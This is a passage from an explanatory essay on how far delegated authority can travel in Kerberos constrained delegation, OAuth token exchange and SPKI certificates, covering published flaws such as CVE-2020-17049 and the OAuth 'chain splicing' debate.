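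### S4U2self and S4U2proxy

Microsoft's Service for User (S4U) extensions, introduced in Windows Server 2003, let the website reach the database without holding Alice's TGT.

Service for User to Self (S4U2self) is for users who did not log in through Kerberos. Suppose Alice signs in to the expenses website from home with a code sent to her phone. The website has verified her identity but has no ticket from her, so it lacks her group memberships. It asks the KDC for a ticket from Alice to itself. The KDC returns one as if Alice had asked for it, usually with her group memberships and other authorisation data inside.

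The KDC's only evidence that Alice is there is the website's claim. K5Wiki's *TGS Requests*, a set of notes for developers of MIT's Kerberos software, confirms that a service needs no special privilege to make the request. This is tolerable because the ticket works only at the website, which could falsely treat a visitor as Alice even without the ticket.

Service for User to Proxy (S4U2proxy) lets the website go further, and Microsoft's name for it is constrained delegation. The exchange runs as follows:

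1. The website asks the KDC for a database ticket. It proves its own identity with its own TGT and attaches Alice's ticket to the website as evidence that she is a visitor.
2. The KDC checks that the attached ticket is forwardable.
3. The KDC looks up the website's account, which contains a list of the services that the website may contact as its users. If the database is not on the list, this form of delegation fails.
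4. The KDC issues a database ticket in Alice's name, copies her authorisation data into it and gives the session key to the website.
5. The website presents the ticket, and the database treats the request as Alice's.

Neuman and colleagues use the forwardable flag for forwarding a TGT. Microsoft also uses it on a service ticket to mean that the service may use the ticket as evidence in step 1.

The forwardable flag matters when the evidence came from S4U2self. If any website could request a ticket from Alice to itself and then use it as evidence, it could reach the database as Alice even when she wasn't using the website. Microsoft therefore has a separate account setting for this. If an administrator has turned it on, the KDC makes the website's S4U2self tickets forwardable. If it is off and the website's list of targets is not empty, the KDC must leave the flag out, and the website can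 act only for users who came to it with their own Kerberos ticket.

A website with both the setting and a list can impersonate any user to every service on its list, except users an administrator has protected. Microsoft's *5.1 Security Considerations for Implementers* says this gives the website "a degree of power similar to that of the KDC itself", so administrators should protect it almost as strongly as the KDC.

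With proxy tickets and forwarded TGTs, Alice's own software initiates the delegation, but with S4U2proxy she does not request it, cannot prevent it and, as Microsoft acknowledges, cannot detect it. An administrator she may never have met decides where a service can use her authority.

A list of targets also has no effect if Alice's computer forwards her TGT to the website. When a Windows service needs to act as a user on another machine, its Kerberos software looks first for a forwarded TGT and tries S4U2proxy only if it finds none.

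### Lists on the back end

The original list belongs to the front end, so the database's administrators cannot control which websites can connect to it as Alice. The front end and back end must also be in the same realm.

Resource-based constrained delegation, introduced in Windows Server 2012, instead puts the list on the back end's account. The database's account specifies which services may access it on behalf of users. According to Microsoft's *3.2.5.2.3 Using ServicesAllowedToReceiveForwardedTicketsFrom*, the KDC checks the front end's list first. If the database is not on it, the KDC checks whether the website is on the database's list, and either listing is enough. The website and the database can also be in different realms, because the database's KDC can make the decision.

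The two lists restrict fan-out differently. Under the original scheme, an administrator can read the website's list and see every back end it may reach. Under the resource-based scheme, that information is spread across the back ends' accounts, and any back end can add the website to its own list without a change to the website's account.

### Users for whom nobody may act

An administrator can also exempt a user from delegation. Under Microsoft's *3.3.5.1 Request Flag Ticket-issuing Behavior*, the KDC must not set the proxiable or forwardable flag on a user's tickets if DelegationNotAllowed is set for that user or, in newer Windows domains, if the user belongs to the Protected Users group.

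If Alice has this setting, her computer cannot obtain a forwarded TGT to give the website, and the website cannot use her ticket as evidence for S4U2proxy. The KDC should also leave the flag off when the website uses S4U2self in her name. The expenses website can still recognise Alice but cannot open the database as her, so applications that depend on delegation will not work for her.

The setting is in effect a depth limit of zero, and an administrator cannot raise it to one or two. Kerberos does not limit the number of hops anywhere else.

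### A chain of three services

Suppose the expenses website does not contact the database directly. It calls a report server, which reads the payroll database. An administrator has filled in the lists on the three accounts:

| Account | May act for its users at |
|---|---|
| Expenses website | Report server |
| Report server | Payroll database |
| Payroll database | (empty) |

The website uses Alice's ticket as evidence to get a ticket for the report server in her name. The report server then needs a ticket for the payroll database, and its only evidence that Alice is involved is the ticket the website obtained through S4U2proxy.

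MS-SFU allows a service to use a ticket issued through S4U2proxy as evidence for another S4U2proxy request. Microsoft's *2.2.4 S4U_DELEGATION_INFO* provides for services to use S4U2proxy several times in succession, and the specification's rules for the KDC cover evidence that came from an earlier use. The rules for the KDC's reply do not mention the forwardable flag, but a chain can continue past the first S4U2proxy ticket only if that ticket has the flag. Microsoft's *S4U_DELEGATION_INFO and Constrained Delegation*, a post for developers, describes a chain through four services.

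S4U_DELEGATION_INFO is a record inside the ticket. It contains the name of the service that the ticket is for, a list of the services that have already delegated, and the length of that list. At each use of S4U2proxy, the KDC copies the old list, adds the requesting service to the end and increases the length by one. Alice's three tickets look like this:

| Ticket | Holder | Client named | Target in the record | Transited services | Length |
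|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Alice | no record | no record | none |
| 2 | Expenses website | Alice | Report server | {Expenses website} | 1 |
| 3 | Report server | Alice | Payroll database | {Expenses website, Report server} | 2 |

The length equals the ticket holder's delegation depth. The website is one hop from Alice and the report server is two. The payroll database adds no hop because it is the verifier.

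When the report server asks for ticket 3, the KDC checks that ticket 2 is forwardable and that the payroll database is on the report server's list of allowed services. It does not check the length of the separate list of services that have already delegated. Microsoft defines the length field as the number of entries in that second list, so it grows with each hop, and the rules set no maximum. A certificate's pathLenConstraint, by contrast, sets in advance how many intermediate certificates may follow.

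Constrained delegation therefore permits named links between services. The website's list does not include the payroll database, so a direct request for a ticket to it would fail. Alice's authority still reaches the database through the report server, because each link is on some service's list. The administrator who allowed the link from the report server to the database may not have considered the website.

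If somebody adds an archive server to the payroll database's list, the chain can grow to three hops without any change to the accounts of Alice, the website or the report server. A CA that sets a limit of 0 can be sure that nobody below it will create another CA with a different name, but no Kerberos account has a setting that gives the website's administrator the same assurance.

In some networks, the lists together do limit the length of a chain. If no sequence of permitted links leads back to a service already visited, a chain through *n* services has at most *n* − 1 hops, so the three services in the table allow at most two. If the archive server's list includes the expenses website, the links form a loop. The KDC's checks would then pass on every round, the record would grow past {Expenses website, Report server, Payroll database, Archive server, Expenses website}, and the chain would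 end only when the tickets expired.

A back end could set its own limit by refusing any ticket whose record lists more than one transited service. Microsoft says a service can use the record to confirm that a ticket did not come directly from the user. Developers on Fedora Hosted, a site for open-source projects, wanted to add the same record to their own Kerberos software because Microsoft's software can apply restrictive policy to it. Microsoft's documents mostly describe the record as an aid to auditing, and Windows has included the transited services in its security logs. OAuth's nested actor claim can hold a similar record.

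Unlike a path of proxy certificates, this record identifies each service that held the authority. The KDC writes the names and signs the data that contains them, so a service cannot simply leave itself out. However, the record covers only delegation through S4U2proxy. If the report server logs in to the archive under its own name and asks for Alice's records, the request appears to originate with the report server.

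### Chains across realms

Tickets also contain a list of realms, which is easy to confuse with the list of services. KDCs in two realms can share a key, so that a user from one can get tickets for servers in the other. If two realms share no key, the user's computer can go through realms in between.

Suppose Alice's account is in SALES.EXAMPLE.COM, the server she wants to use is in LAB.EXAMPLE.COM, and each realm shares a key only with the parent realm, EXAMPLE.COM. Her computer asks the Sales KDC for a TGT that the parent's KDC will accept, and uses it to get another from the parent's KDC that the Lab KDC will accept. The Lab KDC then issues the service ticket, whose transited field contains EXAMPLE.COM.

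The parent realm certifies Alice's identity, as an intermediate CA certifies the bank's, but never acts for her. The transited field therefore records who authenticated the user, while the transited services in S4U_DELEGATION_INFO are the services that acted for her. A ticket can contain both.

Neuman and colleagues set no maximum number of realms. The server that receives the ticket is supposed to check that it trusts every realm in the field to vouch for this user, and must reject the login if it does not. The server's own KDC can do this check and set a flag to show that it did. Alice's computer may ask the KDC to skip the check, but a server that receives a foreign ticket without the flag must check the realms itself or refuse the ticket.

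The check only works if the KDCs on the path were honest, because an untrusted KDC can fabricate the list. As a further safeguard, MIT's software refuses an ordinary request if a foreign realm issued the TGT in the name of a local user. A dishonest KDC in the Lab realm could still lie about its own users, or about users from realms beyond it, but it could not use a TGT it issued to impersonate Alice in an ordinary request to the Sales KDC.

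### How the forwardable check failed

The forwardable flag determines whether a ticket can serve as evidence, but until 2020 the service presenting the ticket could tamper with the flag. Microsoft's *Kerberos KDC Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2020) disclosed that a compromised service with permission to use constrained delegation could alter a ticket that was not valid for delegation and make the KDC accept it. Jake Karnes of the security firm NetSPI had reported the flaw, CVE-2020-17049.

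The weakness was that the KDC's signature covered Alice's authorisation data but not the flags elsewhere in the ticket. The KDC encrypts the website's ticket with the website's key, so an attacker with that key could open the ticket and change the flags. A CA can't raise its own path length limit this way, because the signature of the CA above it covers the limit.

The flaw undermined both the ban on delegating particular users and the rule that kept a website without the extra setting from using S4U2self tickets as evidence. The website still could not choose new targets, because the list is in the KDC's directory and not in the ticket. An attacker also had to control a suitable service first. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 6.6 out of 10 and knew of no attacks when it published the notice.

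The fix adds a second signature, which covers the ticket. Services cannot forge this signature because they lack the KDC's key. Microsoft introduced it in stages because one KDC without the update could break logins for others. Before requiring the signature, administrators had to update all their KDCs and then wait for old S4U2self tickets to expire, which took seven days by default. From July 2021, Windows KDCs with that month's update required the signature, and administrators could no longer turn it off. An update in November 2022 addressed other weaknesses in the signatures on authorisation data.

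In the resource-based form, nobody needed to tamper with the flag, because the KDC could accept an evidence ticket without it. In a February 2020 message to developers of compatible software, *Errata from 2019/12/09*, Microsoft engineer Nadendla (2020) explained that the KDC refused such a ticket only if the user's account was set to forbid delegation. He added that Microsoft had not intended this. That setting is separate from membership of Protected Users. This probably explains why Microsoft's later notice about the flaw, CVE-2020-16996, is addressed to organisations that use both Protected Users and resource-based delegation.

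Hudson (2021), writing from MIT, explained in *Query regarding S4U2Self protocol extension* that the KDC required the forwardable flag when both lists permitted the same link, but not when only the back end's list did. Adding a permission could therefore make a request fail. MIT copied this behaviour, which Hudson called counterintuitive, to stay consistent with Windows.

Microsoft released a correction in December 2020 but left it off by default until March 2021. McCashland (2021), another Microsoft engineer, confirmed in the reply *Clarify the new NonForwardableDelegation flag* that a KDC with the correction immediately refuses evidence that is not forwardable, whichever list permits the link. Administrators can still turn this correction off with a registry setting, but they can no longer turn off the ticket signature this way.

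The correction could break services that relied on the old behaviour. For example, a website might have used its own list to reach one back end, without permission to use S4U2self tickets as evidence. A second back end might have admitted the website through the resource-based form and accepted those tickets. The KDC now denies S4U2self tickets for both back ends.

But Isaac Boukris, the developer to whom McCashland was replying, found in tests that a website with an empty list now receives forwardable tickets through S4U2self without the extra setting. If the payroll database's account names that website, the website can still connect to the database as almost any employee, including those who have never visited the site. The KDC refuses this for users whom an administrator has protected from delegation.

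## Does OAuth token exchange limit the chain at all?

The OAuth standard for token exchange sets no maximum number of hops. As in Kerberos, a party must ask a central service to extend a chain, and the service can refuse. But the Kerberos rules specify what the KDC must check, while the operator of an OAuth authorization server has to choose most of the checks.

An access token is the credential that a program presents when it calls a service protected by OAuth. Suppose Alice's bank runs the authorization server, which issues these tokens, and the travel, booking and payment services have all registered with it. Alice logs in to the bank and approves hotel spending of up to €900. The authorization server then gives the travel service an access token. The token may be a signed JWT or a random string that other services look up with the server. It usually lists scopes, which are short names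 for permissions, such as "hotel-payment".

The travel service now calls the booking service and sends it the token. The booking service could forward the same token to the payment service, but then all three companies would hold the same authority. Token exchange lets the booking service trade the token for a new one suited to its next call. Jones and colleagues specified it in RFC 8693, which the IETF published in January 2020.

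### The exchange request

The booking service's request to the authorization server has four main parts:

- The subject token shows on whose behalf the booking service is asking. In this case it is the token about Alice that came from the travel service.
- The actor token, which is optional, identifies the party that will use the new token. In this case it is the booking service's own credential.
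- The target is the service that will receive the new token, in this case the payment service.
- The scope lists the permissions that the booking service wants there.

If the request has no actor token, the server can only issue an impersonation token, which names Alice alone. If the request includes one, the server can issue a delegation token, which names both Alice and the actor. Jones and colleagues leave that choice to the server's policy.

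An exchange does not normally use up the subject token. The booking service can exchange the same token again to get tokens for ten other payment services, so the standard does not limit fan-out either. It also does not tie the new token's lifetime to the old one's. If a server gives every new token a one-hour lifetime, the chain can continue long after Alice's original token has expired, provided each holder exchanges its token before it expires.

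### The actor claim, read from the outside in

The payment service makes the second exchange. It presents the token it received from the booking service, along with its own credential, and asks for a token to use at the bank. Apart from the expiry time, the result might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "hotel-payment",
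  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-service",
    "act": {
      "sub": "booking-service"
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level fields show that the bank's authorization server issued the token for use at the bank's payment system, and that its subject is Alice. The actor claim, `act`, identifies who is acting for her. The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, the payment service, and the one nested inside it identifies the previous actor, the booking service. Each later exchange adds another layer around the outside, so the earliest actor is always the deepest.

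The travel service was the first to receive Alice's authority, but it is missing from the final token. The token it got through an ordinary OAuth login may identify it only in a separate field, client_id. That field identifies the client that requested the token, so after an exchange it no longer points to the travel service. The final token therefore has two layers, although the payment service is at depth three.

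Another server might have recorded the travel service as an actor from the start. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposal for more uniform actor claims, describes an AI agent that books a business trip for a user also called Alice. The first token there already names the agent in its act claim. With the same approach, the payment service's token would have three layers.

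### Why the bank may not count the layers

Anyone who receives a token must base access decisions only on its top-level claims and the current actor. Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only". The bank may therefore refuse the token because it does not accept the payment service or because the scope does not cover the request, but not because the booking service took part. On a natural reading, it also must not refuse the token because the chain is too long, since counting the earlier actors would mean considering them. Kerberos has no such rule for its list of transited services.

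The rule makes sense because the nested layers establish little. The server that signs the newest token may have copied the older names from a token that another server issued. McGuinness warns that a name's presence in a token does not mean the current issuer independently authenticated that actor. The claims inside an act layer also only identify the actor. An expiry time or an intended recipient has no meaning there, so the layers do not record what each party was allowed to do. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) objects that the authorization server writes the history alone, without cryptographic confirmation from the party that delegated.

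### What the authorization server can refuse

The authorization server has more freedom than the bank's payment system because it decides whether to issue each new token. It must refuse an exchange if either input token is invalid or "unacceptable based on policy". It can also refuse to issue a token for a particular target. The bank could let the booking service obtain tokens for the payment service but not for Alice's account statements, much as a Kerberos administrator lists the services that a website may contact.

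A broad request warrants caution because each scope applies at every service the request names. A client that asks for three scopes at four services is asking for twelve permissions, and the server can return an error indicating that the client named too many targets.

The server could also count the layers in the subject token and refuse to add a fourth, and a product could offer that as a setting. Jones and colleagues do not define or require this check. It is unclear whether a server reading a subject token must follow the rule that earlier actors in the chain are informational only, but the general permission to refuse requests on policy grounds probably covers such a refusal.

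The specification by Jones and colleagues lets operators leave out even more basic checks, such as making the requesting client prove its identity. Without that proof, a thief with one stolen token can trade it for others. The specification recommends limits on scope and lifetime, but unlike SPKI verifiers, it does not force authority to narrow at each hop. Sweeney (2026) criticizes this omission in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*.

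### How may_act compares with a yes-or-no permission

The may_act claim in a subject token names a party that may become the actor, so it seems to determine who may continue a chain. If Alice's token contains a may_act claim for the booking service, the server can accept an exchange by that service and refuse one by anyone else.

The may_act claim is stricter than a yes-or-no permission because it identifies the recipient. But a missing may_act claim doesn't necessarily end the chain, as a missing permission does in SPKI. Jones and colleagues describe checking the claim as something a server *might* do, so an exchange can succeed without one.

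The claim also governs only the next hop. When the booking service exchanges its token, the server decides whether the new token contains a may_act claim and whom that claim names. Under McGuinness's proposal, servers never copy the claim into the tokens they issue. To make the chain stop at the payment service, the bank would have to treat a missing claim as a refusal at every exchange, and then leave the claim out of the payment service's token. That would work like a yes-or-no permission, but only because of the bank's own rule.

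### One service, two layers

Around the start of 2026, a developer named Binula asked the OAuth working group's mailing list whether servers should preserve or merge duplicate actors in a token. In Binula's example, a service received an exchanged token that named it as the actor and then exchanged that token again, which it might do to address a different recipient or to reduce the permissions. The new token contained the service's identifier twice, one inside the other. RFC 8693 does not settle whether to merge such duplicates, and the question seems to have gone unanswered on the list.

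The number of layers in a token is an unreliable count of hops. A careful designer would want the booking service to reduce its permissions before calling the payment service, but doing so adds a layer even though no authority passes to anyone new. Other choices make the count too low. The table compares four ways Alice's authority could reach the payment service and gives the number of layers in the token that the payment service then shows the bank.

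| What happened | Hops from Alice | Layers of act |
|---|---|---|
| The booking and payment services each made one exchange | 3 | 2 |
| The same, but the first token also named the travel service | 3 | 3 |
| The booking service exchanged its token twice | 3 | 3 |
| The booking service left out its actor token, so its new token impersonated Alice | 3 | 1 |

A limit of two layers would block the booking service when it narrowed its token but allow it when it impersonated Alice, even though the authority was passed on equally far in both cases.

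Merging neighbouring duplicates would remove the inflation, but it could also hide real hops, as the exemption for self-issued certificates can. For example, an AI agent might hand part of its task to a subagent that logs in under the same identifier. Merging duplicates that are not neighbours would be worse, because it would hide loops, such as authority passing from the booking service to the payment service and back.

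### Splicing two chains together

Even an accurate count is of little use if the chain is false. On 26 February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya (2026) described a problem, "chain splicing", to the mailing list and attached a longer account, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*. The authorization server checks the subject token and the actor token separately, and RFC 8693 does not require it to check that they belong together.

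Suppose Bob, another customer of the bank, uses a tax service that may read his statements. An attacker controls the booking service, which legitimately holds a token about Alice. He finds a copy of the tax service's credential in a shared log file. He then proceeds as follows:

1. He sends the authorization server the token about Alice as the subject token and the tax service's credential as the actor token.
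2. The server finds that both signatures are genuine and neither token has expired.
3. The server issues a token about Alice in which the tax service is the current actor and the booking service is the previous one.

The server's signature on the new token is valid, but Alice's authority never passed to the tax service. If the bank gives tax services more access than booking services, the attacker may be able to see Alice's statements. If the bank investigates later, its logs will show the tax service as responsible. In one of Chhaya's scenarios, an AI agent that writes radiology reports appears in an oncologist's chain and may gain access to cancer patients' records.

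Chhaya gives a second way to obtain the credential, in which the other agent hands it over willingly. This is less of a forgery, because if the tax service knowingly agrees to use Alice's token, the booking service has passed her authority to it and the record is accurate. The fault is that nobody checked whether Alice or the bank had allowed this hop.

A false history can do harm even though earlier actors are informational only. Chhaya notes that people use the history anyway, for audits and for rules about how many hops separate an agent from a human. The most damaging part of the splice is that it puts the tax service in the outermost layer, which the bank is supposed to take into account.

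Among other remedies, Chhaya suggests limiting chains to three to five layers. That limit would not have stopped this attack, because the false chain has only two.

The evidence comes from the text of the specification. Chhaya used the AI systems Claude and Gemini for analysis and validation, and did not report an attack on a running server. The one real case Chhaya cited was CVE-2025-55241, a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID login service that let attackers impersonate users in other organisations, but that flaw turned out to have different causes.

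### What the mailing list made of it

Ayesha Dissanayaka, who was working on a draft about AI agents that act for users, agreed with Chhaya and called the missing link between the two tokens a "structural blind spot". But Dissanayaka did not think a token could list every permitted actor in advance. An agent may not know which subagent it needs until it is working, so the lists would be very long and would still fail if a different agent had to take over.

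Dissanayaka suggested that the server compare the intended recipient in the subject token with the name in the actor token. The token about Alice is addressed to the booking service, so the server would refuse it if it arrived with the tax service's credential. Chhaya thought this was the right basic check but pointed out a way around it. The attacker could first use the booking service's own credential to ask for a token about Alice addressed to the tax service. If the server issued it, the names would match in the next exchange, so the server also has to decide whether the booking service may involve the tax service.

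Dissanayaka's group was considering such a check at every hop, and the server could ask Alice for approval on her phone if the risk was high. Chhaya supported this but noted that every hop would need a round trip to the authorization server, and that no agent could delegate if that server failed. The check on names also has gaps, since the recipient field in a JWT is optional and can name several recipients.

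On 12 March, Jeff Lombardo, a security specialist at Amazon Web Services, disputed the case for new requirements. He argued that each authorization server's operator must weigh the risks of an exchange, and doubted that one rule could fit them all. He also showed that CVE-2025-55241 resulted from unsigned tokens and a missing check on the customer's organisation. Chhaya conceded that the connection was weaker than the original message claimed.

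Lombardo accepted that implementers needed more guidance and that somebody should standardise chains of actors. He wanted this done in a separate draft, partly because a full chain reveals past dealings that some parties may prefer to keep private. Chhaya agreed, and ended up asking for much less, mainly that the standards name the attacks. As far as Chhaya knew, no mainstream authorization server checked the integrity of chains, because nobody had told the developers to.

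The people who replied agreed that there was a gap but disagreed about who should close it, and RFC 8693 still has no fix. The draft that both Dissanayaka and Lombardo had in mind expired in February 2026, according to Sweeney, who still considered splicing unsolved in July. Sweeney proposes a signed receipt for every hop, and *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) also proposes chains that a verifier can check. The working group's new charter, adopted in June 2026, explicitly covers agents that act for users, so the group now has a mandate to take up such proposals.

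### Chains that cross companies

The examples so far assume that one authorization server serves everyone. In practice, the payment company would probably have its own server, and the bank's server would not recognise its tokens. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine token exchange with an older OAuth method to bridge the gap. Each company is a trust domain, meaning that it has its own authorization server and its own rules. The payment service crosses to the bank in four steps:

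1. It asks its own authorization server to exchange its token about Alice for an authorization grant, a short-lived signed JWT addressed to the bank's authorization server.
2. It presents the grant to the bank's authorization server.
3. The bank's server verifies the signature with a public key that it already trusts, works out which customer the grant is about, and issues an access token.
4. The payment service uses this access token at the bank.

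If the chain continues into a fourth company, the parties repeat the procedure at the next boundary. Schwenkschuster and colleagues set no maximum number of crossings. They recommend that each grant name only one authorization server, so that the bank's server cannot reuse the payment service's grant at another company. But a service at the bank could still start its own exchange and obtain a new grant for that company.

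The record of earlier delegation may be lost when a request passes from one company to another. Alice may have a different customer name at each company, so the servers may change claims, and they may also remove some for privacy. In one of the draft's examples, a bank hides a customer's account type from a payment company that needs only the transaction limit. Recording which services took part earlier is optional, so the payment company's server can remove its list of actors without either server breaking the rules. The bank may then see one layer of delegation where there were five.

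The draft is firmer than RFC 8693 about narrowing authority, since the servers need to verify that a client is not asking for more powerful scopes than its subject token carries. Sweeney objects that the scheme preserves identity without restricting what each hop may do. This objection overlooks the scope check, but it is partly fair because the draft leaves the format of the translated claims open, and both companies must agree on what the claims mean. The draft also advises the bank's server not to issue refresh tokens, which a client uses to get new access tokens. A refresh token could let the payment service keep its access at the bank after Alice had logged out or withdrawn her permission at the payment company.

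The IETF's steering group approved the draft in 2026, and by mid-August it was awaiting editing for publication as a Proposed Standard. Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026), a vendor's summary of the summer's standards work, says the need is urgent partly because AI agents have made access across domains more commonly necessary.

Transaction tokens are used for calls inside one company. A payment might pass through a fraud check, a currency converter and a ledger, and each must link the request to the user, Alice. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) defines a token that is passed along the whole series of calls and carries the user's identity, the calling software's identity and the details of what the user authorised.

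The format preserves this information but does not cap the number of calls. With it, the actor claim can also become a poorer measure of depth. In McGuinness's proposal, which covers transaction tokens too, the current actor changes only when the issuer explicitly names a new presenter. If the fraud check, the converter and the ledger all rely on a token that names the payment service, the token has as many layers at the ledger as at the fraud check. The working group has not finished this specification, and the eleventh revision, from July 2026, expires at the end of January 2027 unless replaced.

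## Why limit depth, and why did some designers refuse to count hops?

X.509 and proxy certificates have a field for a depth limit, while Kerberos and OAuth have none. The designers of SPKI, a certificate format for granting permissions, began with a numeric limit, replaced it in 1997 with a yes-or-no permission to delegate, and later published their reasons along with the arguments of colleagues who disagreed.

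### What a limit is meant to achieve

Alice chose the travel service, but not the booking or payment service. In *Delegation and Agreement Based Certification Policy*, Szabo argues that whether trust carries over from one party to the next depends on whom we trust and with what. Believing that a key belongs to Alice is different from trusting her to vouch for Bob's key, and trusting her to vouch for anybody goes further. Similarly, Alice may trust the travel service to book a hotel without trusting it to decide who else can spend her money.

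A limit also reduces the number of parties whose mistakes can hurt her. Suppose each company in a chain has a 1% chance of leaking its key or misusing its authority in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is about 3% in a chain of three and almost 10% in a chain of ten. Real failures are rarely independent, since companies share software and suppliers, but a longer chain still has more companies that can fail.

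Some issuers need a direct relationship with every holder. A government department may license a company only after the company has signed an agreement. If the company could pass the licence to a subcontractor, the subcontractor would hold the department's authority without having signed an agreement.

Verifiers also prefer short chains because they must check a signature for every certificate. An attacker could send a server very long chains just to keep it busy. Clarke (2001), in *SPKI/SDSI HTTP Server / Certificate Chain Discovery in SPKI/SDSI*, describes a web server at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that used SPKI/SDSI certificates, which can form chains of any length. The visitor's software does the harder job of searching for a chain that proves permission, and the server checks only the chain it receives. After one successful check, the server can sign a single certificate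 that grants the visitor the same permission directly. The visitor presents that certificate next time, so the server checks the long chain only once.

A server can also refuse chains above a length it chooses, as OpenSSL does by default after about 100 intermediate certificates. This protects the server without requiring issuers to decide how far authority may be delegated, so saving work is a weak reason to put a limit in the credentials. Clarke's shortcut makes depth harder to measure, because a server that replaces ten certificates with one leaves only one to count. A limit would still work only if the server copied the number of remaining hops into the new certificate.

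### Hop counters in networks

The last common reason for a limit is to end loops, as hop counters do in computer networks. Every packet in version 6 of the Internet Protocol (IP) has a hop limit from 0 to 255. Each router subtracts one before forwarding the packet and discards it if the result is zero. If two routers each treat the other as the way to the destination, the packet bounces between them until the limit reaches zero. Version 4 calls the field "time to live" because its designers meant it to measure seconds, but in practice routers count hops.

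A packet's sender does not need to predict the route. Many systems start the hop limit at 64, which is more than most routes need, and setting it too high only lets a lost packet circle for longer. Setting the limit too high for delegated authority lets extra parties use that authority.

The IP hop limit also doesn't measure trust. It is unsigned, so a router could raise it, and crossing three routers instead of thirty doesn't make a packet more believable. Neighbouring routers do sometimes use the limit to check distance. They send each other packets with the value 255 and reject anything lower, since any router in between would have subtracted one. This shows that the packet came from a neighbour, but the receiving router still needs some other reason to trust that neighbour.

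The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which sets up internet phone calls, has a similar field called Max-Forwards. It usually starts at 70, and each proxy server that forwards a call request subtracts one. If Alice forwards her office number to her home and her home number to her office, proxies can pass a request along at most 70 times before one refuses it with a "too many hops" error.

SIP proxies can also send one request to several destinations at once, in which case the counter provides much less protection. If an attacker sets up two addresses that each forward to both, the number of requests doubles at every hop and could reach 2⁷⁰, more than a billion trillion, by the seventieth. In 2008 the IETF began requiring proxies that split requests to check for loops. It also added a second limit, Max-Breadth, on how many branches can be active at once. A proxy that splits a request has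 to divide this limit among the copies.

Loops do less harm in a chain of credentials. If the booking service passes authority to the payment service, which passes it back, attenuation ensures that the booking service ends up with no more than it had. An X.509 path may not contain the same certificate twice. SPKI certificates can define names in terms of other names, which could produce a circle, but Ellison and colleagues describe how a verifier can avoid this without counting hops. Given an unordered pile of certificates, it applies only those that define a name as a key, then repeats this with the results. A hop limit matters more where each hop triggers work, such as another call or program, because a loop then consumes resources even if nobody gains authority.

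### How SPKI lost its number

*Simple Public Key Certificate* (Ellison, Frantz and Thomas, 1997) gave each grant of authority an optional MAY-DELEGATE modifier. Its value was a whole number from 0 to 254, or an asterisk for infinity. The default was 0, which meant that the recipient could not delegate. In a valid chain, each certificate's number had to be lower than the one before it, though an asterisk could follow another asterisk. wolfSSL mistakenly applied this rule to X.509 certificates, where equal values are allowed.

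The draft let users pass all their authority to a temporary key for a short time. Doing so used up one level, even though both keys belonged to the same person.

By November 1997, Ellison and colleagues had replaced the numeric depth limit with the optional word "propagate". The recipient could delegate only if the certificate contained that word. The change kept two of the old field's 256 possible values, zero and infinity.

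The 1999 document, *SPKI Certificate Theory*, records the arguments of the three camps.

One argument for not controlling delegation is that restrictions on it don't work. Someone who has permission to do something but not to delegate it can lend out their private key, or keep the key and run a service that signs whatever the intended recipient sends. The restriction might also backfire by teaching people bad security habits.

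A yes-or-no control lets an issuer forbid further delegation, which is sometimes necessary. For example, the US Commerce Department had a say in which encryption software companies could export. It might have a key with the power to declare software exportable, and might delegate that power to manufacturers. It would presumably want a legal agreement with each manufacturer and would issue a certificate only to show that the agreement existed, so it would not let a manufacturer pass the power on.

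**A number.** An issuer might want to restrict depth in order to control how widely a permission spreads.

The group chose the yes-or-no permission, although each option still had supporters in 1999. It rejected a numeric limit mainly because of the "inability to predict the proper depth of delegation". A holder may always need one more level, for example to create a temporary signing key for a laptop, so the issuer's first guess could be far off. The group added that nothing controls the width of the delegation tree, so limiting its depth does not tightly control how far permissions spread.

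### Does a ban on delegation work?

The no-control argument applies to a hop limit as well as to a yes-or-no permission, since a holder with no hops left can still lend out the key. The group conceded that the argument had "logical appeal", but assumed that people would value their keys too much to lend them or would keep them in hardware that prevents copying. A holder could still use such hardware to sign on request, though the group thought that a lack of network connections might make this harder.

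That last point is much weaker now. The same document anticipates a world in which all machines are always online, and a signing service is easy to run on such machines. The reply about valuing keys has held up better, because lending a key is much riskier than delegating. A certificate for a subcontractor could cover one permission for one day, while a borrowed key works for everything its owner can do until the owner replaces it.

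The verifier also loses information when holders get around a ban on delegation. If a manufacturer signs export declarations for another company, the Commerce Department sees only the manufacturer's signature. In OAuth terms, the ban has turned delegation into impersonation. Ellison and colleagues explain in both 1997 drafts that SPKI lets holders delegate partly to give them less reason to lend their keys.

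For the Commerce Department, a ban on delegation may still be worth having. The manufacturer has signed an agreement and is responsible for every declaration made with its key, whoever asked for the signature. It could still sign for somebody else, but the ban makes clear to honest manufacturers what the agreement allows and makes dishonest ones liable. A ban is much less useful when the issuer has no contract with the holder and no way to find or punish them.

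The group accepted the no-control reasoning on a related question. Some issuers might want a manager to be able to hand out a permission without using it. The group decided not to offer this, because the manager could create a second key and delegate the permission to it. Doing so has no downside for the manager, whereas lending a key to another company is risky. That may be why the group thought it worthwhile to ban delegation but pointless to ban use.

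The yes-or-no permission also has a gap. An SPKI certificate can grant authority to a key or to a name that a key's owner defines, such as "Acme's export office". Without permission to delegate, Acme cannot pass on authority granted to its key. But if the certificate grants authority to a name Acme defines, Acme can connect that name to any key, including another company's, so the official who issued the certificate loses control over who can use it. Ellison and colleagues present this as a useful freedom, because Acme can keep a long-lived key safely offline and connect the name to a new everyday key from time to time.

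### Could anyone predict the right depth?

The strength of the prediction argument depends on who sets the limit. Public CAs commonly use a limit of 0, which suggests they can predict the depth. Depth is harder to predict in Clarke's office example, where a system administrator lets the human resources (HR) manager decide who can read internal documents. The manager passes this power to an HR employee, who authorises somebody in the finance department but does not let them authorise others.

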